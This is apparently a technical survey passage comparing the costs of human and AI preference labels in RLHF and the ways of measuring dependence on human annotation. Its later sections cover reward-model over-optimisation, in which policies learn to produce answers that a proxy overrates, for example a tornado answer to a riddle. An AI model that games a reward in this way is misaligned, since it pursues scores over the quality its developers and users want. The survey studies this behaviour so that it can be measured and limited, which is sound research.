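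Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $16 in total, and judging them cost $1,053 because Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes on each pair and used the majority. Two votes per pair, one for each order of the answers, would have cost a sixteenth as much. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority. Extra votes only reduce noise, so they are a poor use of money when the judge is this consistent and make more sense where scores vary. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts judging at a cent or less per evaluation and proposes spending a fixed number of queries mainly on the answers whose scores vary most.

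In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained on AI data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending. The AI data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where they tested both. This doesn't show that AI labels are better value than human labels for the same answers, because the two datasets contained different answers and the policies first learned to imitate the preferred ones. Another language model scored the results, and the researchers checked its choices against their own on only 50 items per task. They agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

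### A judge that grades every answer

The costs discussed so far are for labels bought before reinforcement learning. A direct judge grades every answer during the run, so its cost grows with the length of the run.

Liu and colleagues describe one such run in enough detail to price it. They trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The policy ran on four computers with eight Nvidia A100 processors (GPUs) each, and the reasoning judge took four more of the same kind. The run lasted about 120 hours:

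$$4 \times 8 \times 120 = 3840 \text{ GPU-hours for the judge}$$

The policy used the same amount, so judging doubled the compute. Liu and colleagues also had to train the judge, so in total it took more compute than the policy. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's reasoning, in two or three passes of about 10 hours each on eight GPUs. They then ran 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs, at about 20 hours per hundred steps. Together that adds 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, not counting the compute the larger model used to score some 164,000 training examples.

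Developers often use weak judges because stronger ones cost more to run. Liu and colleagues tested non-reasoning judges with up to 14 billion parameters, but stopped at 8 billion for reasoning judges because of the cost. Longer reasoning also raised the cost. Their judge wrote 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high, while its agreement with the larger model (on a scale where 100 is perfect) rose from 80 to 86 to 89. High effort used about 23 times as many tokens as low effort for nine more points of agreement, though policies trained against the low-effort judge failed more severely.

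Comparing answers takes even more compute than scoring them. In this setup the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. Scoring them takes eight judgements, but comparing every pair takes 28, and the number of comparisons rises with the square of the number of answers. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, and they didn't attempt larger experiments with it.

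A reward model avoids most of this expense because it produces a score without writing any text. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of judges that try out websites before comparing them, notes that a trained reward model can be cheaper to run and more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge if it has enough training data from the same kind of task. But the developer has to pay for that data, which an off-the-shelf judge doesn't need, and may have to pay for more as the policy changes.

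### The whole bill

Policy training costs about the same whoever gives the feedback, so we can leave it out of the comparison. The rest of the cost is

$$C = n\,c + m\,j + W + a\,h$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels bought before training, and each costs $c$. The judge grades $m$ answers during training at $j$ each. Writing the criteria, including instructions, rubrics and any answer key, costs $W$. People label $a$ pairs to audit the result, at $h$ each. With ordinary human feedback, $c$ equals $h$ and $m$ is zero.

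The judging term hides several multiplications. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, breaks down the similar cost of scoring benchmarks with a judge into the number of items, the calls per item, the tokens per call, the price of those tokens and an allowance for failed calls. It warns that this can dominate an experiment's budget. In Liu and colleagues' run, each step used a batch of 1,024 and eight answers per prompt. If the batch counts prompts, the judge graded 8,192 answers per step and 9.8 million over the whole run. (If it counts answers, the total is 1.2 million and the judging costs below for the commercial models fall by a factor of eight.)

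Suppose the human alternative needs 100,000 labels at $1.30 each, and every project also spends $5,000 on criteria and $2,600 on an audit of 2,000 pairs. Each AI label or judgement uses 982 tokens of reasoning, a direct judge reads 1,000 tokens per answer, and an A100 costs $2 an hour. The hourly rate, the reading length, and the criteria and audit costs are invented for the example.

| Source of the reward | Labels | Judging | Criteria and audit | Total |
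|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, human labels | $130,000 | – | $7,600 | $137,600 |
| Reward model, labels from GPT-6 Sol | $2,300 | – | $7,600 | $9,900 |
| Direct judge, GPT-6 Luna | – | $5,800 | $7,600 | $13,400 |
| Direct judge, own 8-billion-parameter model | – | $10,700 | $7,600 | $18,300 |
| Direct judge, GPT-6 Sol | – | $116,000 | $7,600 | $123,600 |
| Direct judge, GPT-6 Astra | – | $581,000 | $7,600 | $588,600 |

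AI labels for a reward model are still by far the cheapest option, but they cut the total cost by a factor of 14, compared with 57 for the labels alone. Criteria and audits now make up three quarters of the cost, so a cheaper labelling model would save very little more. The cost of a direct judge depends almost entirely on the model used. Sol costs nearly as much as the human labels, and Astra costs more than four times as much.

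The direct judge also has a fixed cost for a run of a given length, however few human labels it replaces. At these prices, judging with Sol is cheaper only if the alternative would need more than about 89,000 human labels. The break-even point is 447,000 labels for Astra and about 8,200 for the developer's own small judge. If human labels cost $10 each, Sol's break-even point falls to about 11,600. But the audits would then cost more too, because crowdworkers can't check answers that only an expert can judge.

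Audits can cancel the saving in a small project. Suppose a developer needs only 10,000 labels, which would cost $13,000 from people or $230 from Sol. If the developer uses Sol but has people check 2,000 pairs at each of five points in training, the checks require 10,000 human labels and cost $13,000. A project with human labels also needs some audits, so only the extra checks count against AI feedback.

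These cost comparisons assume that each route produces an equally good policy. For two of the three base models in Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness test, 10,000 human-labelled pairs, costing $13,000, gave better results than any amount of AI data they tried. Adding AI data stopped helping well before spending reached $1,000, and for the third model, Olmo-3-7B, the win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached that level. On summaries, the human data never matched the AI data. Human preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models worse than before training. Banerjee and colleagues think that a stronger generator might raise the limit on what AI data can achieve. With the models they used, a developer who wanted the better helpfulness result could not have reached it by buying more AI labels, so the $13,000 of human data would have been the cheaper choice.

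## How is dependence on human annotation measured, and how far has it fallen?

Human-annotation dependence is the amount of human labelling a pipeline needs to reach a given quality. It should be more stable than savings in dollars, which soon go out of date because prices change every few months. But researchers measure it in several ways, and the same project can look almost free of human labour on one measure and heavily dependent on it on another.

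### Counts, shares and agreement

The simplest measure is the number of human labels, but studies define a label in different ways. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) combined human and AI annotation of social-science texts. For news sentences, it counted each judgement as a label, so a budget of 500 covered 100 sentences with five judgements each. For online comments, it counted each comment as one label, even though comments had between one and five votes. Similarly, an InstructGPT ranking of nine answers can count as one label or as 36 pairwise comparisons.

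Papers also differ in which labels they count. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge that never saw the correct answers. They write that about a hundred labelled examples are enough to calibrate the judge, that is, to adjust its probabilities so that answers it scores at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, but they used 1,024 for the reinforcement learning run. Neither number includes the data used to turn a general language model into a judge.

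Another measure is the share of labels that come from a model:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{n_{\text{AI}}}{n_{\text{AI}} + n_{\text{human}}}$$

Constitutional AI used 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones, so AI produced 57% of the total. Generating twice as many AI comparisons would have raised that share to 73% without reducing the number of human labels. The 57% is also an average across two objectives, with a model doing all the labelling for harmlessness and none of it for helpfulness.

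Researchers often report agreement instead, as evidence that AI labels could replace human ones. For $n$ items, with AI label $\hat y_i$ and human label $y_i$, it is the fraction that match:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

If the AI label is a probability, the more likely option counts as its choice. Lee and colleagues' 78% for PaLM 2 Large is a figure of this kind. Some agreement comes from luck, and how much depends on the task. In one of Wang and Li's datasets, news reports of political gatherings, people had labelled 2,700 of 4,271 events as protests. A labeller that always answered "protest" would agree with them 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts the agreement $A_e$ that chance would produce:

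$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A labeller that always answers "protest" gets a kappa of zero. When labellers choose between two answers shown in random order, the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$, is 0.5, so 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56.

Human disagreement also limits how often any labeller can match a person's label. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, people agree with one another only about 63% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, treat this as roughly the ceiling for any labeller, but the true ceiling lies somewhere between 63% and 75.5%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If people agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, a labeller that always predicts the majority view would match a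 single person's label 63% of the time. If each person instead picks the majority's answer with the same probability $p$ on every pair, two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This equals 0.63 when $p$ is about 0.755, so the same labeller would match 75.5% of the time.

Nor does a high figure distinguish noise from bias in the remaining errors.

### How many human labels would do the same job?

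A matched-budget measure avoids some of these problems by fixing the quality of the result and comparing the number of human labels needed to reach it. If one method needs $n_S$ human labels to do as well as a reference method does with $n_H$, then

$$\text{saving} = 100\left(1 - \frac{n_S}{n_H}\right)$$

Wang and Li use this formula for a statistical task. A researcher wants to know, for example, whether protests are more common relative to rallies in some regions than in others. A language model labels all the news reports, and a regression relates the labels to region and year. Because the model's mistakes could distort the answer, people label a random sample, and the researcher uses their labels to correct the rest:

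$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the prediction based on the AI label and $Y_i$ is the human label. $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the report and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that a person labels it. If people label one report in ten, each error they find counts ten times, to represent errors in the unlabelled reports. On average the corrected values equal the human labels, however biased the AI is. Better AI predictions leave smaller errors to correct, so fewer human labels give the same precision.

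Wang and Li compared two versions of this method. One kept the model's probability for every category, and the other kept only the most likely category. With 200 human labels and Claude Sonnet 5 as the labeller, the version with probabilities had a typical error of 6.478 percentage points on the political events. The version with single categories had an error of 6.756 points with 200 human labels and 4.531 with 400. A straight line between those two values gives the number of labels it would need to reach 6.478:

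$$n_H = 200 + \frac{6.756 - 6.478}{6.756 - 4.531}\times 200 \approx 225, \qquad 100\left(1 - \frac{200}{225}\right) \approx 11\%$$

Across the three language models tested, the saving at the budgets the paper highlights was 7–11% on political events, 6–12% on news sentences and 0–6% on hate-speech comments. The saving also varied with the budget. For the events labelled by Sonnet 5, it fell to under 8% at 400 labels, and for one model on the hate-speech comments, it was negative when people had labelled only 45 comments.

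These percentages are far below the savings of 90% or more that researchers report for preference labels, but the two aren't comparable, because both of Wang and Li's versions already use AI labels. The 6–12% is only the benefit of keeping the probabilities. Using AI labels at all saves more, and their data allow a rough estimate of how much. With 450 human labels and no AI, the error on political events was 5.19 points. By the same interpolation as above, the method with AI probabilities reaches that error with 320 to 345 human labels, a saving of 23–29%. The same calculation gives 12–18% for hate-speech comments and 8–15% for news sentences. Interpolating over such wide gaps probably makes these estimates a little low, but the method without AI was fairly basic, and a better one would reduce the saving.

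The savings are modest partly because the correction has to remove the AI's bias, and only human labels can do that. Preference training usually has no such step, so replacing most human comparisons with AI ones saves much more labour but passes any bias the AI labels share into the reward model.

The matched-budget measure is also hard to use in practice, because finding $n_H$ requires enough human labels to show how quality grows with their number, and the developer hoped to avoid collecting those labels. Studies of preference training therefore tend to compare a method with an entire existing human dataset, which may contain many more labels than were needed.

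### Sending people the pairs that the AI gets wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report one of the largest savings of this kind. They claim to match full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels by finding the pairs that an AI labeller probably got wrong and having people label those.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. For each pair they then compute how far the reward model scores the answer that GPT-4o chose above the one it rejected:

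$$\Delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels, and such labels are usually right. A gap close to zero or negative means that the reward model failed to learn the label despite training on it, either because GPT-4o mislabelled the pair or because neither answer is clearly better. Xu and colleagues sort the pairs by this gap, reverse the labels at the very bottom without human review, and have people label the pairs just above those.

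The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the AI labels with larger gaps. The researchers leave out the other AI labels as doubtful, but they leave out fewer in later rounds as the data improve. They repeat each human label several times, usually four, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. They run this process for several rounds on a quarter of the dataset, then use the last reward model to label all of it.

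Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 pairs of dialogue responses from HH-RLHF and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. People labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500). The reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on dialogue, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% on summaries, compared with 78.8%. They then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model.

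| Labels used for training | Dialogue: wins against starting model | Summaries: wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The dialogue result is more informative because GPT-4o's labels alone produced no improvement there, which left room for human labels to help. Human labels on selected pairs helped much more than the same number on random pairs. In a separate test with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, five rounds of selected human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated those labels nor left out doubtful AI ones. With both steps, accuracy reached 87.7%. In the random-pair arm, the researchers mixed the human labels in with the rest and took neither step, so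 the advantage in the table comes from both the selection and these steps.

On summaries, GPT-4o's labels alone gave a win rate within one point of the full human dataset's. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so a developer might match the full dataset's result on this task without any human labels. The 7% is then the amount of human labelling Xu and colleagues chose to use, and is little guide to how much the task needs.

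No new annotators took part, either, and the "human" labels came from the existing datasets after some cleaning. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with (25% for HH-RLHF and 20% for the summaries). They treated the resulting labels as correct, both when their method asked for a human label and when they measured accuracy. They did this because mistaken human labels tend to be among the pairs that the method picks out as difficult. Policies trained on the cleaned labels also did better than those trained on the originals.

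But the cleaning used the entire human dataset, which the 6–7% figure doesn't count. It also made the task easier, because the method depends on a reward model learning the labels, and the cleaning removed those that are hard for a reward model to learn. In real use, people would see the most difficult pairs and would probably disagree about many of them. Xu and colleagues expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

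*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) uses a router to decide whether to send each comparison to people or to a language model. Training a router to identify which comparisons need a person requires examples labelled by both, and those human labels should be included in the total amount of human annotation.

### Spreading a few hundred labels over a large dataset

Selection works only if the AI labeller is already right about most pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif study groups whose preferences language models don't share. For these groups, the labels have to come from people, and only a few hundred are affordable. They extend these labels to a large unlabelled dataset using a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

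They feed the model each labelled prompt with the preferred answer and again with the rejected one, and record the activations $h$ from layers just past the middle of the network. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, learns to tell the two apart:

$$f(h) = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

In each unlabelled pair, the probe marks the answer with the higher $f(h)$ as preferred. With up to 500 labelled pairs, it can label 50,000 more, which are then used for ordinary preference training.

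The probe recovered information about preferences from small models' activations that did not show up in their answers. Qwen 3 0.6B was no better than chance at choosing the preferred answer on any of three datasets, but a probe on its activations was right 57.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, 62.1% on UltraFeedback and 75.3% on Nectar. A larger judge, Qwen 3 14B, beat the probe without any labels on UltraFeedback (71.2%) and Nectar (89.9%), but scored only 47.2% on HH-RLHF.

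GPT-4 generated the preference labels in UltraFeedback and Nectar, which may be why a strong model agrees with them so well. The probe therefore replaced AI labels on those two datasets, and only the HH-RLHF results test whether it reduces the need for human labels.

Galatolo and Beloucif report that their method consistently beats training directly on the same number of labels, and in most settings is competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many. If so, it would save 98–99% of the labels. But the evidence comes from another AI judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, which compared the policies' answers to 500 prompts. On HH-RLHF, a newer Qwen model of the same size could not pick the answer that people preferred. Unless Qwen 2.5 14B is better at this, its verdicts on that dataset are weak evidence of whether people would like the new policy.

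Results on HH-RLHF also show how much agreement depends on the reference labels. None of the models Galatolo and Beloucif tested agreed with the dataset's labels more than 51.2% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 74.7% in Xu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o is a stronger model, but its answers were also compared with labels that a reward model had cleaned.

### Where people remain in the pipeline

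A pipeline can use human work at other stages even if a model makes every comparison. The table covers three pipelines, from the criteria to the final evaluation. The most recent is described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its V4 models.

| Stage | Constitutional AI | Lee and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Researchers wrote 16 principles | Researchers wrote the labelling instructions | Developers curated training data with rubrics |
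| Prompts and examples | People wrote 42,496 harmful prompts | People wrote the Reddit posts, and the summaries that the starting model imitated | Developers assembled fine-tuning data and prompts for each subject area |
| Human preferences behind the models | The starting model had RLHF on human helpfulness labels | PaLM 2 came ready-made, and the count leaves out its training | A "minimal set" of human annotations |
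| Judgements used as the reward | People made 135,296, a model 182,831 | A model made all of them in the AI-feedback arm | The policy grades the answers on tasks that are hard to verify |
| Evaluation | Crowdworkers compared the models | Three raters judged each of about 2,000 items | Includes standard benchmarks with human-written questions |

DeepSeek has moved furthest from ordinary RLHF. For tasks with a checkable answer, it uses simple programs and tests. For the rest, it has dropped the conventional reward model and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy both to write answers and to grade them with rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this gives better performance with only a minimal set of varied human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. The description of the method doesn't quantify "minimal" or say how many human labels the older approach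 would have needed, so the saving can't be calculated.

Kimi, another family of Chinese models, also relies on AI judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the reward in Kimi K2 (2025) as a form of self-criticism that uses a rubric to compare pairs of answers. Kimi K3 (2026) uses a judge that writes its own rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither Kimi's developer nor DeepSeek reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far people would agree with the scores if they checked them.

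Kimi K3's judge also automates the criteria, the stage that seemed least likely to be automated, and some evidence suggests this can work. *Writer-R1* (2026), a study of creative and other open-ended writing, trained a small model on 19,000 rubrics written by a larger one. The study reports that answers revised with its rubrics scored as well as those revised with human-curated rubrics when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the answers, and slightly better with two later DeepSeek models (0.864 against 0.838 for the newest).

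A model can also learn to write criteria from human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did this for long research reports. Policies trained with the learned rubrics did better than those trained with general human-defined rubrics or with rubrics from GPT-5. This method uses human comparisons at an earlier stage, to teach the model which criteria to write.

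### Has the work gone, or moved?

Models have taken over the routine comparison of ordinary answers more completely than any other part of annotation. In Constitutional AI, a model compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, so no person had to read them. A developer who changed the principles could produce the same number of comparisons again without hiring anyone.

Other annotation work now happens earlier, and many projects share it. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, that its developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs curated by people and AI together. Someone who downloads it can truthfully claim to have collected no labels, though people did help produce the training data. Each further project that uses the model adds nothing to that human work, so the number of human labels per trained model can fall a long way even if the total stays the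 same.

Sharing works only while the new users want roughly what the original annotators wanted. Galatolo and Beloucif studied this using the PRISM dataset, which records participants' locations and ages. In a model that had only learned to predict text, the activations for preferred and rejected answers formed distinct clusters. After the usual training on human preferences, the difference was much smaller or had disappeared. They take this as a sign that models trained this way make poor judges for people whose preferences differ from the mainstream. They did not directly measure the models' labelling accuracy on PRISM, but if they are right, these people will have to supply their own labels, and a saving measured on standard datasets won't apply to them.

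Leaving people out weakens a study's claims most at the evaluation stage. Bai and colleagues had people judge the finished policies, as did Lee and colleagues. The largest savings are reported by Xu and colleagues and by Galatolo and Beloucif, who used language models for evaluation too. Their results therefore show that a policy trained on few human labels can satisfy an AI judge, but satisfying people may take more human labels.

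## Why does training harder against a reward model eventually make answers worse?

An answer can get a high score from a reward model because it is good or because the model overrates it. Training favours high scores whatever their cause, so a policy that learns to write better answers can also learn to write overrated ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt.

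| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly puts A above B, and those two make up 98% of what the model writes. Its mistake is to put C, the worst answer, at the top. If a developer tested it on random pairs of different answers, it would pick the better one 92% of the time. But best-of-n keeps the highest score, and the more answers it draws, the more likely it is that one of them is C:

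| Samples | Chance of choosing C | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

With up to four samples, selection mostly replaces B with A, and quality rises. Beyond four, it mostly replaces A with C. At 100 samples, the average selected answer is much worse than an unselected one, although the proxy reward has risen throughout.

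Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy still gets a high proxy reward on new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks the quality of its answers.

### Random errors are not enough

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth. The comparison explains why a selected answer tends to be worse than its score suggests, but not why quality should fall.

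Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI study that first measured the effect carefully, work through the simplest case. Let the proxy score be the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected gold reward of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

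If the error varies as much as the gold reward does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so selecting harder never makes answers worse on average. An error common to every answer is even less of a problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy still ranks answers perfectly if it overrates them all by the same amount.

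Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are larger among the answers that optimisation favours. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so it learns that length is good. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps, but the reward model keeps scoring them higher. Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline they measured came from failures of this kind, outside the range of the training data. They call this a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

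### A reward model in place of people

Tracing how answer quality rises and then falls requires ratings at many levels of optimisation, which would take a great many human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its scores as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

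One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy selected "A sponge". The proxy scored this answer 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With 100 samples, the proxy selected an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

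Gao and colleagues describe these curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ for each method and proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much gold reward the first steps of optimisation add, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

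The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so

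$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For best-of-n with invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The divergence for $n$ samples is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The curve is flat near the peak. The gold reward is already 0.99 at 16 samples and still 1.16 at 60,000, so with these numbers a developer who searches too far wastes computation but loses little quality.

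Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, where KL divergence keeps growing with each training step. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, also invented values, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats and is back at its starting level by 55 nats. The peak's position is also very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats, whereas lowering the best-of-n coefficient by the same fifth, from 0.2 to 0.16, moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 9.8 nats.

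Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. The researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

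KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

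### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models made over-optimisation milder. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the curves for every proxy with the same $\alpha$ by varying only $\beta$, which fell as the proxy grew. In the formula above, a lower $\beta$ means a later and higher peak.

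Policy size mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They tried only these two sizes.

The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. At any given divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Even so, developers can't rely on the penalty to make a reward model safer to optimise, and they still have to find out when to stop.

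With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more labels gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, and large proxies generally improved faster than small ones. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement in gold reward over training on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of labels.

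Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, an MIT study, supply one for the height of the peak. They suppose that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Nobody can learn from the comparisons about an answer that doesn't appear in them. (Real reward models do generalise to new answers. The theory covers this only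 through $p$.)

So the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. With ten times as many labels, it should rise by about 2.3 nats, whatever the starting number. In best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, the number of samples worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but under both forms each further label raises the peak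 by less than the one before. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse.

### What cheap labels can and can't fix

These results seem to favour AI feedback because it makes labels cheap. At the prices used earlier, the $13,000 that pays for 10,000 human labels would buy about 570,000 from GPT-6 Sol. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, 57 times as many labels justify about four more nats of optimisation. The labels needn't be very accurate, either. In another test, the researchers added random noise that reversed a third of the labels, more often when the two answers were close in quality, and the peak still grew in much the same way.

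But in all these experiments the gold model both labelled the training pairs and scored the final answers, so by definition the labeller was never consistently wrong. With AI feedback, the labeller can be consistently wrong, and more labels don't correct those errors. They only reduce the sampling error that comes from learning on limited data.

The example of answers A, B and C already shows the result, because quality peaks at four samples even though the proxy rewards contain no sampling error. Those rewards are what a reward model would learn from unlimited labels by a labeller who overrates C. GPT-3.5 made this kind of error in the Tencent study, where it preferred detail to correctness. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say that a reward based on AI feedback inherits the labelling model's blind spots.

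However, sampling error alone can cause over-optimisation. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves this for a fixed list of possible answers and a limited number of comparisons. When the policy picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, the standard estimate can lead it to a bad one. Cheap labels reduce sampling error, so they should let a developer optimise further before quality falls. How much further depends on the size of the labeller's consistent errors, which no number of AI labels can reveal. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people really want.

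When labels are collected matters as well as how many, because a policy may rarely write an answer like C until training has begun to favour it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model at intervals. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with one round. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$.

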